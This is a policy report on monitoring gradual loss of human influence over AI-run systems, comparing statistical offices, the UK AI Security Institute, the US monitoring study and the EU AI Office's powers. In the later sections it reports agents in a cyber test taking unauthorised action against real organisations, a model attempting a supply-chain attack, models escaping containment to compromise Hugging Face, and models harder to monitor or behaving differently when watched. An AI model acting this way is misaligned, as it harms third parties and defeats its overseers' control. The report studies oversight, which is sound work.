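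Outsiders noticed quickly, because several provinces published their own price indexes. The economist Alberto Cavallo then collected prices from supermarket websites and found that they rose about 20% a year from late 2007 to early 2011, while the official index rose about 8% a year. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online prices he collected roughly followed the official figures, so the use of online prices is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

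In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, protected by parliamentary immunity, began announcing an average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in 2013 for failing to supply accurate data and lifted the censure only in 2016, after a new government had suspended the price index for months to rebuild it. The national statistics agency, INDEC, had also stopped publishing a poverty rate after reporting 4.7% for early 2013. The next rate it published, in 2016, was 32.2%.

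Argentina had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official price index, so understating inflation cheated the bondholders. It had also issued securities that paid out when the economy grew fast enough. A change of base year lowered measured growth for 2013 to just below the threshold for payment, and in 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay holders of these securities about €1.3 billion. In 2024 an Argentine court convicted Moreno over the manipulation of the price index, which had begun in 2007.

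Greece prosecuted Andreas Georgiou, a statistician whose figures the European Union (EU) accepted. The country had misreported its public finances for years. In October 2009, after an election, its official forecast of that year's deficit rose within weeks from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%. Georgiou, who had worked at the International Monetary Fund for two decades, became head of the new statistics authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the figure without reservation, though it had often expressed reservations about earlier Greek figures.

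Prosecutors nevertheless accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit and so helping foreign lenders impose austerity. Courts dismissed the main charge more than once, but prosecutors revived it. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for the lesser offence of sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. The European code of practice for statistics leaves such decisions to the head of the office so that nobody votes on a deficit figure. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

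Greece's false figures hid how much it was borrowing until lenders became alarmed, and in 2010 it needed €110 billion in emergency loans. Accurate figures would not have eliminated the debt, but they might have forced a correction while it was smaller.

The EU then gave Eurostat the power to inspect national accounts at the source and made governments liable to fines for manipulating them. Spain was the first to be fined, paying about €19 million in 2015 for misreported health spending in the region of Valencia. American and Argentine statisticians have no comparable body to appeal to, since the IMF can censure a country but cannot compel it to submit to an audit.

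### Four kinds of interference

| Interference | Main safeguard | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing leaders | A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 |
| Cutting budgets | Funding set for several years | US price collection, 2025 |
| Changing definitions | Published methods, outside review and an overlap of old and new | INDEC after 2007; the Super Intelligence question |
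| Delaying publication | A release calendar that ministers cannot alter | INDEC's poverty rate |

McEntarfer's fixed term gave her very little protection. The law gives the commissioner four years "unless sooner removed", and does not limit the reasons for removal. Congress could add such a limit, but the courts might strike it down, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 with a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Protection from removal is also not enough, because Georgiou completed his five-year term and the prosecutions continued after he left. Statisticians also need immunity for official decisions made in good faith, and someone to pay their legal costs.

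Budget cuts are harder to recognise as interference. In 2025 BLS stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the staff, and it had to estimate more of the missing prices from less similar goods or more distant places. This made the figures less reliable, even if no official wanted a lower inflation rate, and gave people a reason to distrust the agency. Multi-year funding would help, but American agencies mostly depend on annual votes. When Congress failed to pass funding in October 2025, the government shut down, and BLS never produced an unemployment rate for that month.

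Political interference is hardest to police when it takes the form of a changed definition, because definitions can also change for honest reasons. Outside experts are supposed to tell the difference, but in early 2025 the Commerce Department disbanded the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, a panel of independent economists and statisticians that had advised the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau. Federal rules adopted in 2024 require departments to let their statistical agencies choose their own methods, but these rules did not keep the president's wording out of the survey.

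Political pressure can also affect the methods that produce or protect the figures. According to boyd's *Today's Census News is a Big Deal* (2026), the White House told the Census Bureau in 2026 to stop using its newer techniques for protecting confidentiality and return to withholding or rounding figures, which delayed some data. She also describes a report on voting by noncitizens that political operatives produced inside the Bureau without naming authors, explaining its methods or measuring data quality. boyd is a fierce critic of the administration's census policy, but readers can easily check whether a report names its authors. A rule requiring names and methods in every release would take little effort to follow.

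Delays are easier to notice when an agency announces its release dates in advance. American agencies schedule their main economic reports long before the results are known, so people notice a missing report the same morning. Argentina now has such a calendar too, but the pressure has shifted to when new methods are introduced. Marco Lavagna, the head of Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, resigned in February 2026 when the government postponed a price index with updated weights that he had been about to introduce.

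The table omits the safeguard that worked best at BLS, which was its large staff. BLS employs about 2,000 people, most of them civil servants who use published methods, and they kept working without their commissioner. INDEC also had experienced staff, but the government replaced or sidelined many of them, so a large staff is not enough by itself to protect an agency.

### Why figures on AI would be easier to bend

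Cavallo could expose INDEC because people roughly agreed on what inflation was. If supermarket prices rise by 20% and the official index rises by 8%, the gap needs an explanation. Argentina's official rate was too low by a factor of about 2.5. Honest estimates of American AI use at the end of 2025, however, differed by a factor of more than four, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes such gaps mostly to measurement. A government could therefore distort an AI figure as badly as Argentina distorted inflation and still stay within the range of honest estimates.

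Human influence over AI-run systems has no internationally agreed definition, so a minister can raise it on paper by counting quick approvals as human decisions. Unemployment does have one, which labour statisticians agreed through the International Labour Organization, and a government that departs from it has to do so in public. AI is easier to define than human influence, but its boundaries are also loose. The Census Bureau's definition in 2025 covered any software that does tasks "normally requiring human intelligence" and listed data analytics as an example. Depending on how strictly it is read, that definition could include most spreadsheets or exclude half of what it appears to cover.

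The Super Intelligence order could still lead to a larger change. For now, only the name differs, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. But it also gave the president's science adviser sixty days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses human abilities. If Congress adopted a similar definition and the Bureau had to follow it, the share of firms reported as using AI might fall from 25% to almost none, even if no firm dropped its software and no official falsified an answer.

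A government that promotes AI would probably want adoption to look high and the loss of human influence to look small. It could achieve both by defining "AI" and "human decision" broadly. So a monitor should not take its definitions from the ministry responsible for AI, or from an executive order. Its founding law could list the decisions it must track, such as hiring, lending and welfare claims, and require it to record how long a person spent on each and whether that person could have decided otherwise. If a later director changed the definition of a human decision, anyone with access to these records could still recalculate the total under the old one.

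Freezing the definitions would be a mistake, though, because the monitor could then never fix a question as confusing as the Census Bureau's first one on AI. A better rule would require the monitor to run the old and new wordings side by side for a while and to publish both results with its reasons for the change. This would not stop a determined president, but it would have slowed the change of October 2026, and readers would now know how much of the rise in "do not know" answers came from the new wording.

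A new monitor would also be more fragile than BLS. If it had thirty staff and its director had invented half of its methods, removing the director might be enough to end the work. Governments have also put pressure on fiscal councils, which are small and easy to defund. It would be safer if a second body, which the same government could not dismiss or defund, independently collected some of the same evidence. Argentina's provinces and Cavallo did this for inflation, but they needed only shop prices, which anyone can check in a shop or online, whereas firms hold the records of who rejected a job applicant.

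## AI safety institutes and effects on society

Statistical offices know a great deal about firms but very little about the AI those firms use, whereas AI safety institutes specialize in AI itself. These government bodies test the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, for dangers such as helping a user attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the first, also studies how AI affects the people who use it.

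### A testing body inside government

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the broad purpose of developing the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding AI's risks. "Sociotechnical" covers the people and organisations around a technology, so this purpose could include studying human influence.

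In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont (2025), a director who joined later that year, welcomed "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*. Ministers could make the change by announcement because the institute is a research organisation within a government department, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties.

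The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests many models before their public release, but only with the companies' agreement. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had done pre-release testing on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

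Two weeks later the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government. The White House's objection did not concern the quality of the tests, and the institute had no legal right it could invoke in response.

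If a developer refuses access to its models, an institute can still test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### The Societal Resilience team

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* described a new Societal Resilience team, set up to monitor how frontier AI is deployed in different settings and give the government evidence-based assessments of the risks. This task is closer to monitoring human influence than anything a statistical office has been asked to do. The team began with four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and financial market instability. It also hoped to follow AI's effects on the labour market,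 education, healthcare and justice.

Overreliance is the closest of these to a loss of human influence. If the engineers who balance an electricity grid come to accept an AI's decisions because they can no longer check them, people have lost influence over the grid, even if it runs better than before. But the team describes the danger as accidents and widespread failures, and a monitor that looks for failures would count a smoothly running grid as a success.

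The plan was to map where people use frontier AI, including unapproved uses, then study who is vulnerable, build indicators to track the risks over time, and test remedies. The indicators would matter most to a monitor. By May 2026, the institute's blog had only two posts in the Societal Resilience category, both from July 2025, but the institute files some of its research on society under other headings. One is "Human Influence", which the institute uses to mean AI's influence on people, whereas this report uses the phrase to mean people's influence over AI-run systems.

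### Voters, companions and financial agents

The most substantial public evidence is a chapter on societal impacts in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure.

To measure how AI models persuade people, researchers asked participants their views on political issues before and after a conversation with a model, and compared the change with that in a control group. More than 76,000 people took part, and the journal *Science* published the results. Larger models shifted opinions more, but training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect more than making it larger did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Because the experiment measured the effect on people who had agreed to talk to a model about politics, it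 cannot show how much AI is already changing public opinion.

A survey of nearly 2,500 British voters found that 32% of those who used chatbots had researched election topics with one in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Randomised trials then found that chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation about as much as ordinary internet searches did. This is reassuring about accuracy, although the institute notes that other studies have disagreed. It doesn't settle who has influence over voters, since a company that runs a popular chatbot could shape which issues they think about without telling them anything false.

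The survey on emotional use had 2,028 participants, chosen to match the British census. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The standard error of the first figure is about one percentage point, so a second survey of the same size would usually detect a change of four points. The survey could become a useful indicator if the institute repeated it with the same wording.

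The researchers also followed a Reddit forum for users of the companion service Character.AI. During one outage, posts rose from the usual 33 or so an hour to about 1,000, and many described anxiety or disturbed sleep. The forum had 2.5 million users, so at most one in 2,500 was posting in any given hour. The study shows that some people suffer when a companion disappears, but not how many.

The study of financial agents is the most relevant to AI-run systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, using external tools, such as a trading account, through interfaces called MCP servers. The researchers picked out more than 1,000 finance listings from 27,899 public listings of these servers. An AI model sorted the finance listings into five levels by how much autonomy they allowed, and people checked its work. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new listings shifted towards the top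 two levels, which let an agent carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data.

That measures authority, which adoption surveys do not. But it counts what developers offer, so a server that nobody uses counts as much as one that moves millions of pounds a day. The institute did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed, and the data exclude private systems inside banks. The chapter offers no other data on critical infrastructure, so there is little public evidence on overreliance, the priority closest to human influence.

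The institute deliberately limits the chapter to effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Gradual disempowerment is a very diffuse effect. For example, if an insurer replaces its claims handlers with a model that has been on sale for two years, the change involves no new capability and so falls outside the chapter's scope.

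The institute promised regular editions of the report, but by late November 2026 it had not announced a second, though it had published related work. In February it described a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit. It later extended its work on agents to 177,000 tools, in a study it presents as a monitoring method. If a second edition used the same survey questions and the same five levels of autonomy, readers could start to track several one-off findings over time.

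### The US center and the monitoring of deployed systems

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, as the Census Bureau is. In March 2026 it published NIST AI 800-4, a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after putting them to use. For this study, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring:

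| Kind of monitoring | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliable correct answers to compare with are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI change each other's behaviour |
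| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

A system could pass the first five kinds of check while people lost influence over it, and only the sixth kind of monitoring could cover that loss. For example, a city's housing office might use AI to rank applicants. The ranking works as designed, the service never goes down, caseworkers understand the scores, nobody has hacked the system and it breaks no law. But if the caseworkers never depart from the ranking, and every other city has bought the same system, people have largely stopped deciding who gets a home.

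"Human flourishing" is an awkward test because people could be healthy, prosperous and content in a society where they had no say. A monitor that measured only their well-being would miss their loss of influence. The phrase also appears in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Rao and colleagues cite.

The study also explains why large-scale effects escape notice. Many organisations learn about harm from AI incidents, meaning particular events in which a system hurts someone, but a harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one case. The housing applicants could each receive a defensible decision, leaving no incident to log. Developers of open-weight models also can't easily follow what happens to a model after other people download it.

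Other barriers affect every kind of monitoring. Workshop participants complained about a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and about companies treating information as proprietary. Methods are not standardised, qualified staff are hard to hire, and people struggle to check outputs as fast as AI produces them. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The British studies of a public forum and public tool listings are vulnerable to it, since nobody has shown that activity there resembles activity inside a bank.

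Rao and colleagues set out to document challenges, and their study does not measure human influence. To keep the study tractable, they cover an AI system and whatever directly interacts with it, and exclude societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI. In the housing example, they would consider one city's system but not its adoption by all the other cities. The two leading English-speaking institutes have limited their work in nearly the same way.

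### Whether to widen the remit

The argument for moving that line begins with the staff's knowledge. *Navigating the uncharted* argues that government can study questions that might otherwise be neglected, and that the institute can combine technical expertise with knowledge from inside the state. Staff who have watched agents work unsupervised for hours know what to ask a bank about them. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. An institute that sees such a change before a model is released could warn a statistical office that its questions would soon be out of date.

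The institute also has first-hand experience with agents, which few social scientists have. In 2026 it discovered that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others depend on. But the incident suggests that testing is difficult enough to occupy the institute fully. It was still working on the security of its own test environment in October.

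Beaumont's praise for a focused remit reflects this worry about dilution. A team that tests whether AI can help with biological weapons has a clear and urgent question, and a wide social programme could draw money and senior attention away from it. But the institute already does some social research and hasn't abandoned testing. About five of the roughly forty items on its blog between February and October 2026 concerned how people use AI, how it treats them or how criminals exploit it. That small share could grow without crowding out the rest if ministers paid for it separately. If they didn't, work on the slow problem would probably lose money and attention to work on the urgent one, as Sahoo's argument about policy myopia implies.

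The institute's limited skill in social measurement is a more serious problem. The persuasion study shows that it can run a very large experiment well, but a monitor also has to keep its figures comparable for years, which statistical offices do routinely. The institute could supply questions about agents and leave the fieldwork to those offices, which would also reduce the new expertise it had to hire.

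Critics worry more about its dependence on companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in July 2026 that the safety institute has world-class technical capacity but relies on voluntary cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models and intervene when it finds harm. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that make the most powerful models, and oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urges the prime minister, Andy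 Burnham, to keep that promise.

The institute's social research has so far needed less cooperation from companies, which is an argument for the wider remit. No company could have stopped the survey of 2,028 people or the count of public tools. But companies hold the best records of how people use AI. The institute has an agreement with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and research on AI's economic effects, and one with Microsoft that covers societal resilience. Either company could withdraw if a finding embarrassed it.

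Combining the two jobs might make this worse. Suppose the institute found that customers of a particular assistant were losing the ability to make decisions without it. The company could respond by withholding its next model from safety testing, and a director might reasonably decide that early access to the model mattered more than reporting the finding bluntly. Separate bodies would not face that trade-off. Legal powers to demand access to models would also remove much of it. The EU's AI Office has some of these powers, but a British minister would have to persuade Parliament to create them.

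The remaining objection is that ministers control the institute's focus. They dropped bias from its work in 2025 without legislation, and could drop overreliance in the same way. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The main advantage of this arrangement is that a person in both posts can warn ministers quickly. However, she would be less well placed to publish a finding that the government's own use of AI was weakening human influence.

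### Public findings and private advice

The institute only partly passes the first of the four tests, which concerns mandate. Its Societal Resilience team is formally assigned to monitor deployment, but ministers can change that assignment, and the institute's main public report excludes diffuse effects. The US center has published a study of monitoring but has not taken on the task of monitoring society. Neither body can compel a company to hand over data.

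Independence is harder to judge, because much of the work of Britain's AI Security Institute is private. Until December 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also briefs national security teams and runs exercises with them. The institute has good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would be dangerous. That reason does not apply to a survey about companionship or a count of decisions made without human review, so a monitor of human influence could publish nearly everything.

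The institute's record of disclosure is mixed. It disclosed misconduct by its own agents, which an organisation concerned only with its reputation might have hidden. But the trends report combines results and names no models or companies, so readers learn that some systems have weak safeguards but not which ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the government as the report's publisher. A statistical office's methods and release calendar can protect unwelcome figures, but the institute has no fixed date for the report's second edition and no legal duty to produce one.

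There is also no duty to respond, though private advice can still have a striking effect. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the pace of AI progress (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he published the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the letter's central warning, which the directors call highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency.

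Prime ministers rarely respond to official reports within a day. But the letter supported a policy Burnham was about to announce, and he could have withheld a less convenient one. The passages he quoted also concern control of the AI systems themselves, rather than people's influence over the economy and the state.

Parliament had less success getting the institute's attention. In July, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting, and on 7 September it complained that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

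## The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office can fine a company for refusing to let it test a model, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A panel of 60 scientists can alert the Office to a systemic risk. The Office can then demand documents, test the model and ask the company to withdraw it. But it can use these powers to address a loss of human influence only if such a loss counts as a systemic risk.

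### What the Act means by systemic risk

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 3* defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced ones. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights, public security, or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale from a model's developer to the companies that build products on it, and on to their customers.

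A slow loss of human influence meets much of this test. If employers, banks and benefit offices all hand decisions to products built on a few models, the effect spreads in this way and reaches the whole of society. The negative effects need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so nobody has to wait for them to happen.

The word "specific" is the main obstacle. Software that rejects job applicants, for example, does not need a frontier model. If an older model would have the same effect, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 3 also defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and it is unclear whether losing a say in a decision harms people if the decision turns out well for them.

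A lawyer could argue for a broader reading. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that a less advanced model may pose systemic risks through its reach.

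But classification only determines which companies have extra duties. A company whose model qualifies because of its reach must look for systemic risks, which the definition still ties to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's examples are help with chemical or biological weapons, problems controlling autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Discrimination is the closest of these to a loss of human influence because both can build up through thousands of ordinary decisions. But testers can find discrimination in a model's answers, while detecting dependence on the model requires studying what people do with those answers.

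The Act therefore probably covers gradual disempowerment only where evidence links it to a capability specific to frontier models. Such evidence may become easier to find as AI moves from tasks a weak model can do, such as sorting job applications, to tasks that require a very capable agent, such as running a purchasing department for a month without supervision.

### From an alert to a fine

Only the panel can issue a "qualified alert". Article 18 of the Commission's rules for the panel, *Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, requires a simple majority of its 60 members, or 31, so an expert worried about dependence would have to persuade 30 colleagues.

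*Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and include a point of contact at the company that provides the model.

The words "concrete" and "identifiable" fit a model that helps people attack power stations better than they fit a trend in who makes decisions. However, the first ground omits the word "systemic", so the panel might argue that it does not have to show a link to high-impact capabilities. The article's title refers to systemic risks, which counts against that argument.

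After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and "may" then use its powers:

| Article | What the Office can do | Condition | Time limit for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance, or the panel needs them for its work | Set in each request |
| 92 | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | The documents were not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Set in each request |
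| 93 | Ask for mitigation, restricted sales, withdrawal or recall | For mitigation, an evaluation must first raise serious and substantiated concern | None in the article |

The panel has a role at two of these stages. Under Article 91, *Power to request documentation and information*, it can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if it gives good reasons. Article 92, *Power to conduct evaluations*, lets the Commission appoint panel members to do the testing. The Office can investigate systemic risks in this way only in models it has already classified as having systemic risk, so the panel might first have to use the second ground for an alert.

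The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting any measure under Article 93, *Power to request measures*, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding. Under Article 101, a company that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert, to give reasons for ignoring it or to decide by any date. The procedure therefore fails the last of the four tests, the duty to respond, although a neighbouring article contains such a duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a national regulator that suspects a breach by an AI system (in the Act, a product built on a model) under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. The Office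 then has four months to announce that it will act or to give its reasons for not acting. Lawmakers could extend this rule to the panel's alerts with a short amendment.

### The panel's members and their independence

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and no country may have more than three. Thirteen come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning. Most members work at universities, and others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

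The panel is well protected from influence by AI companies. Article 68 requires its members to be independent of any AI provider, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Members have less protection from the Commission, which chose them, decides after two years whether to keep them, and can disregard their alerts. They have also signed declarations of confidentiality, so a member who thought the Commission had suppressed a warning could not simply publish the evidence.

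The panel members' expertise fits the Act's definition more closely than it fits the task of monitoring human influence. The Commission sought people who knew about testing models, cyberattacks, computing power and "emergent systemic risks". Monitoring human influence would also require people who study how hospitals, banks and ministries make decisions, and who could judge whether a clerk who approves 600 recommendations a day is actually making decisions.

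The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3 defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. This gives it some distance from national governments, since no single prime minister can redirect it as British ministers redirected their institute. But the Commission also wants Europeans to use more AI. In late 2026 the Office was inviting European AI firms to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. A finding that public services depend too heavily on AI would embarrass the Commission, which had urged them to adopt it.

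The Commission also negotiates with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based and where the government opposes international regulation of AI. If a trade dispute made an investigation inconvenient, the Commission could leave an alert unanswered without breaking Article 90.

The July amendments provide for the Office to have "adequate resources", but they do not override the EU's budgetary procedure, so they create no protected budget. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, some of it from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

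### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The July amendments kept that date but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies that put AI into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The delay matters for human influence because the postponed rules are the ones that require people to oversee particular decisions.

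The same amendments made the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose underlying model comes from the same company or group of companies, and of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. In these cases it can enter a company's offices, copy its records and order it to preserve data. A company that defies a formal order can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

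But the rule for companies that make both the system and the model does not cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. People could lose a great deal of influence in these areas. National authorities supervise the excluded systems, so a monitor would have to collect the evidence country by country.

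The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties. His firm represents AI companies before the Office, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

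The first serious cases concerned AI agents that attacked other organisations. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had broken containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

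The Commission had reported no qualified alert by 25 November. The panel had still informally influenced what two leading companies had to explain. It could suggest questions about dependence in the same way, without the 31 votes needed for a qualified alert.

The Act may not fully cover even these attacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing, since Article 3 excludes models used only for research or development before their release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by panel member Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. If lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers a model that broke into another company's computers, they would find it far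 easier to dispute a case about nurses who no longer use their own judgement.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other campaign groups ask the Office to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A monitor of human influence would have the same problem, since companies have little reason to report that their customers can no longer manage without them.

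### What providers must assess

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act. The July amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", because a company that follows one is not legally presumed to have complied.

Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must always assess four systemic risks from their most capable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include dependence on AI or a gradual loss of human influence.

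The code uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. A housing office that always follows an AI's ranking can switch the software off at any time, so it has not lost control in this sense, even if no caseworker remembers how to rank applicants. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the cultural side of disempowerment, in which AI shapes what people want, but it requires a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Staff can stop checking an AI's work without anyone manipulating them.

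Signatories must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and must consider relevant information from the AI Office and the panel when they do. The panel could therefore publish evidence about dependence that each company would have to consider. A company could still conclude that the risk was not systemic, and the narrow definition would make that conclusion defensible.

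If a company did accept dependence as a systemic risk, it would have to make people responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, namely oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Few organisations that use AI have made anyone responsible for dependence in this way.

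The panel may yet take up the subject. At its November meeting it discussed the scope of its first work, which includes "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", and the Office invited members to propose further topics. The Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism had already come closer to the subject that month with *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, whose subtitle refers to "human agency". Its members can advise the Commission but cannot demand a company's records.

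### A triage model without a fault

Suppose 200 hospitals in nine EU countries buy software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software comes from several suppliers, but every version runs on the same frontier model. With the software, fewer patients die while waiting. In the first year nurses change 12% of the rankings. By the fifth year they change 1%, and the hospitals have stopped training new nurses to rank patients themselves.

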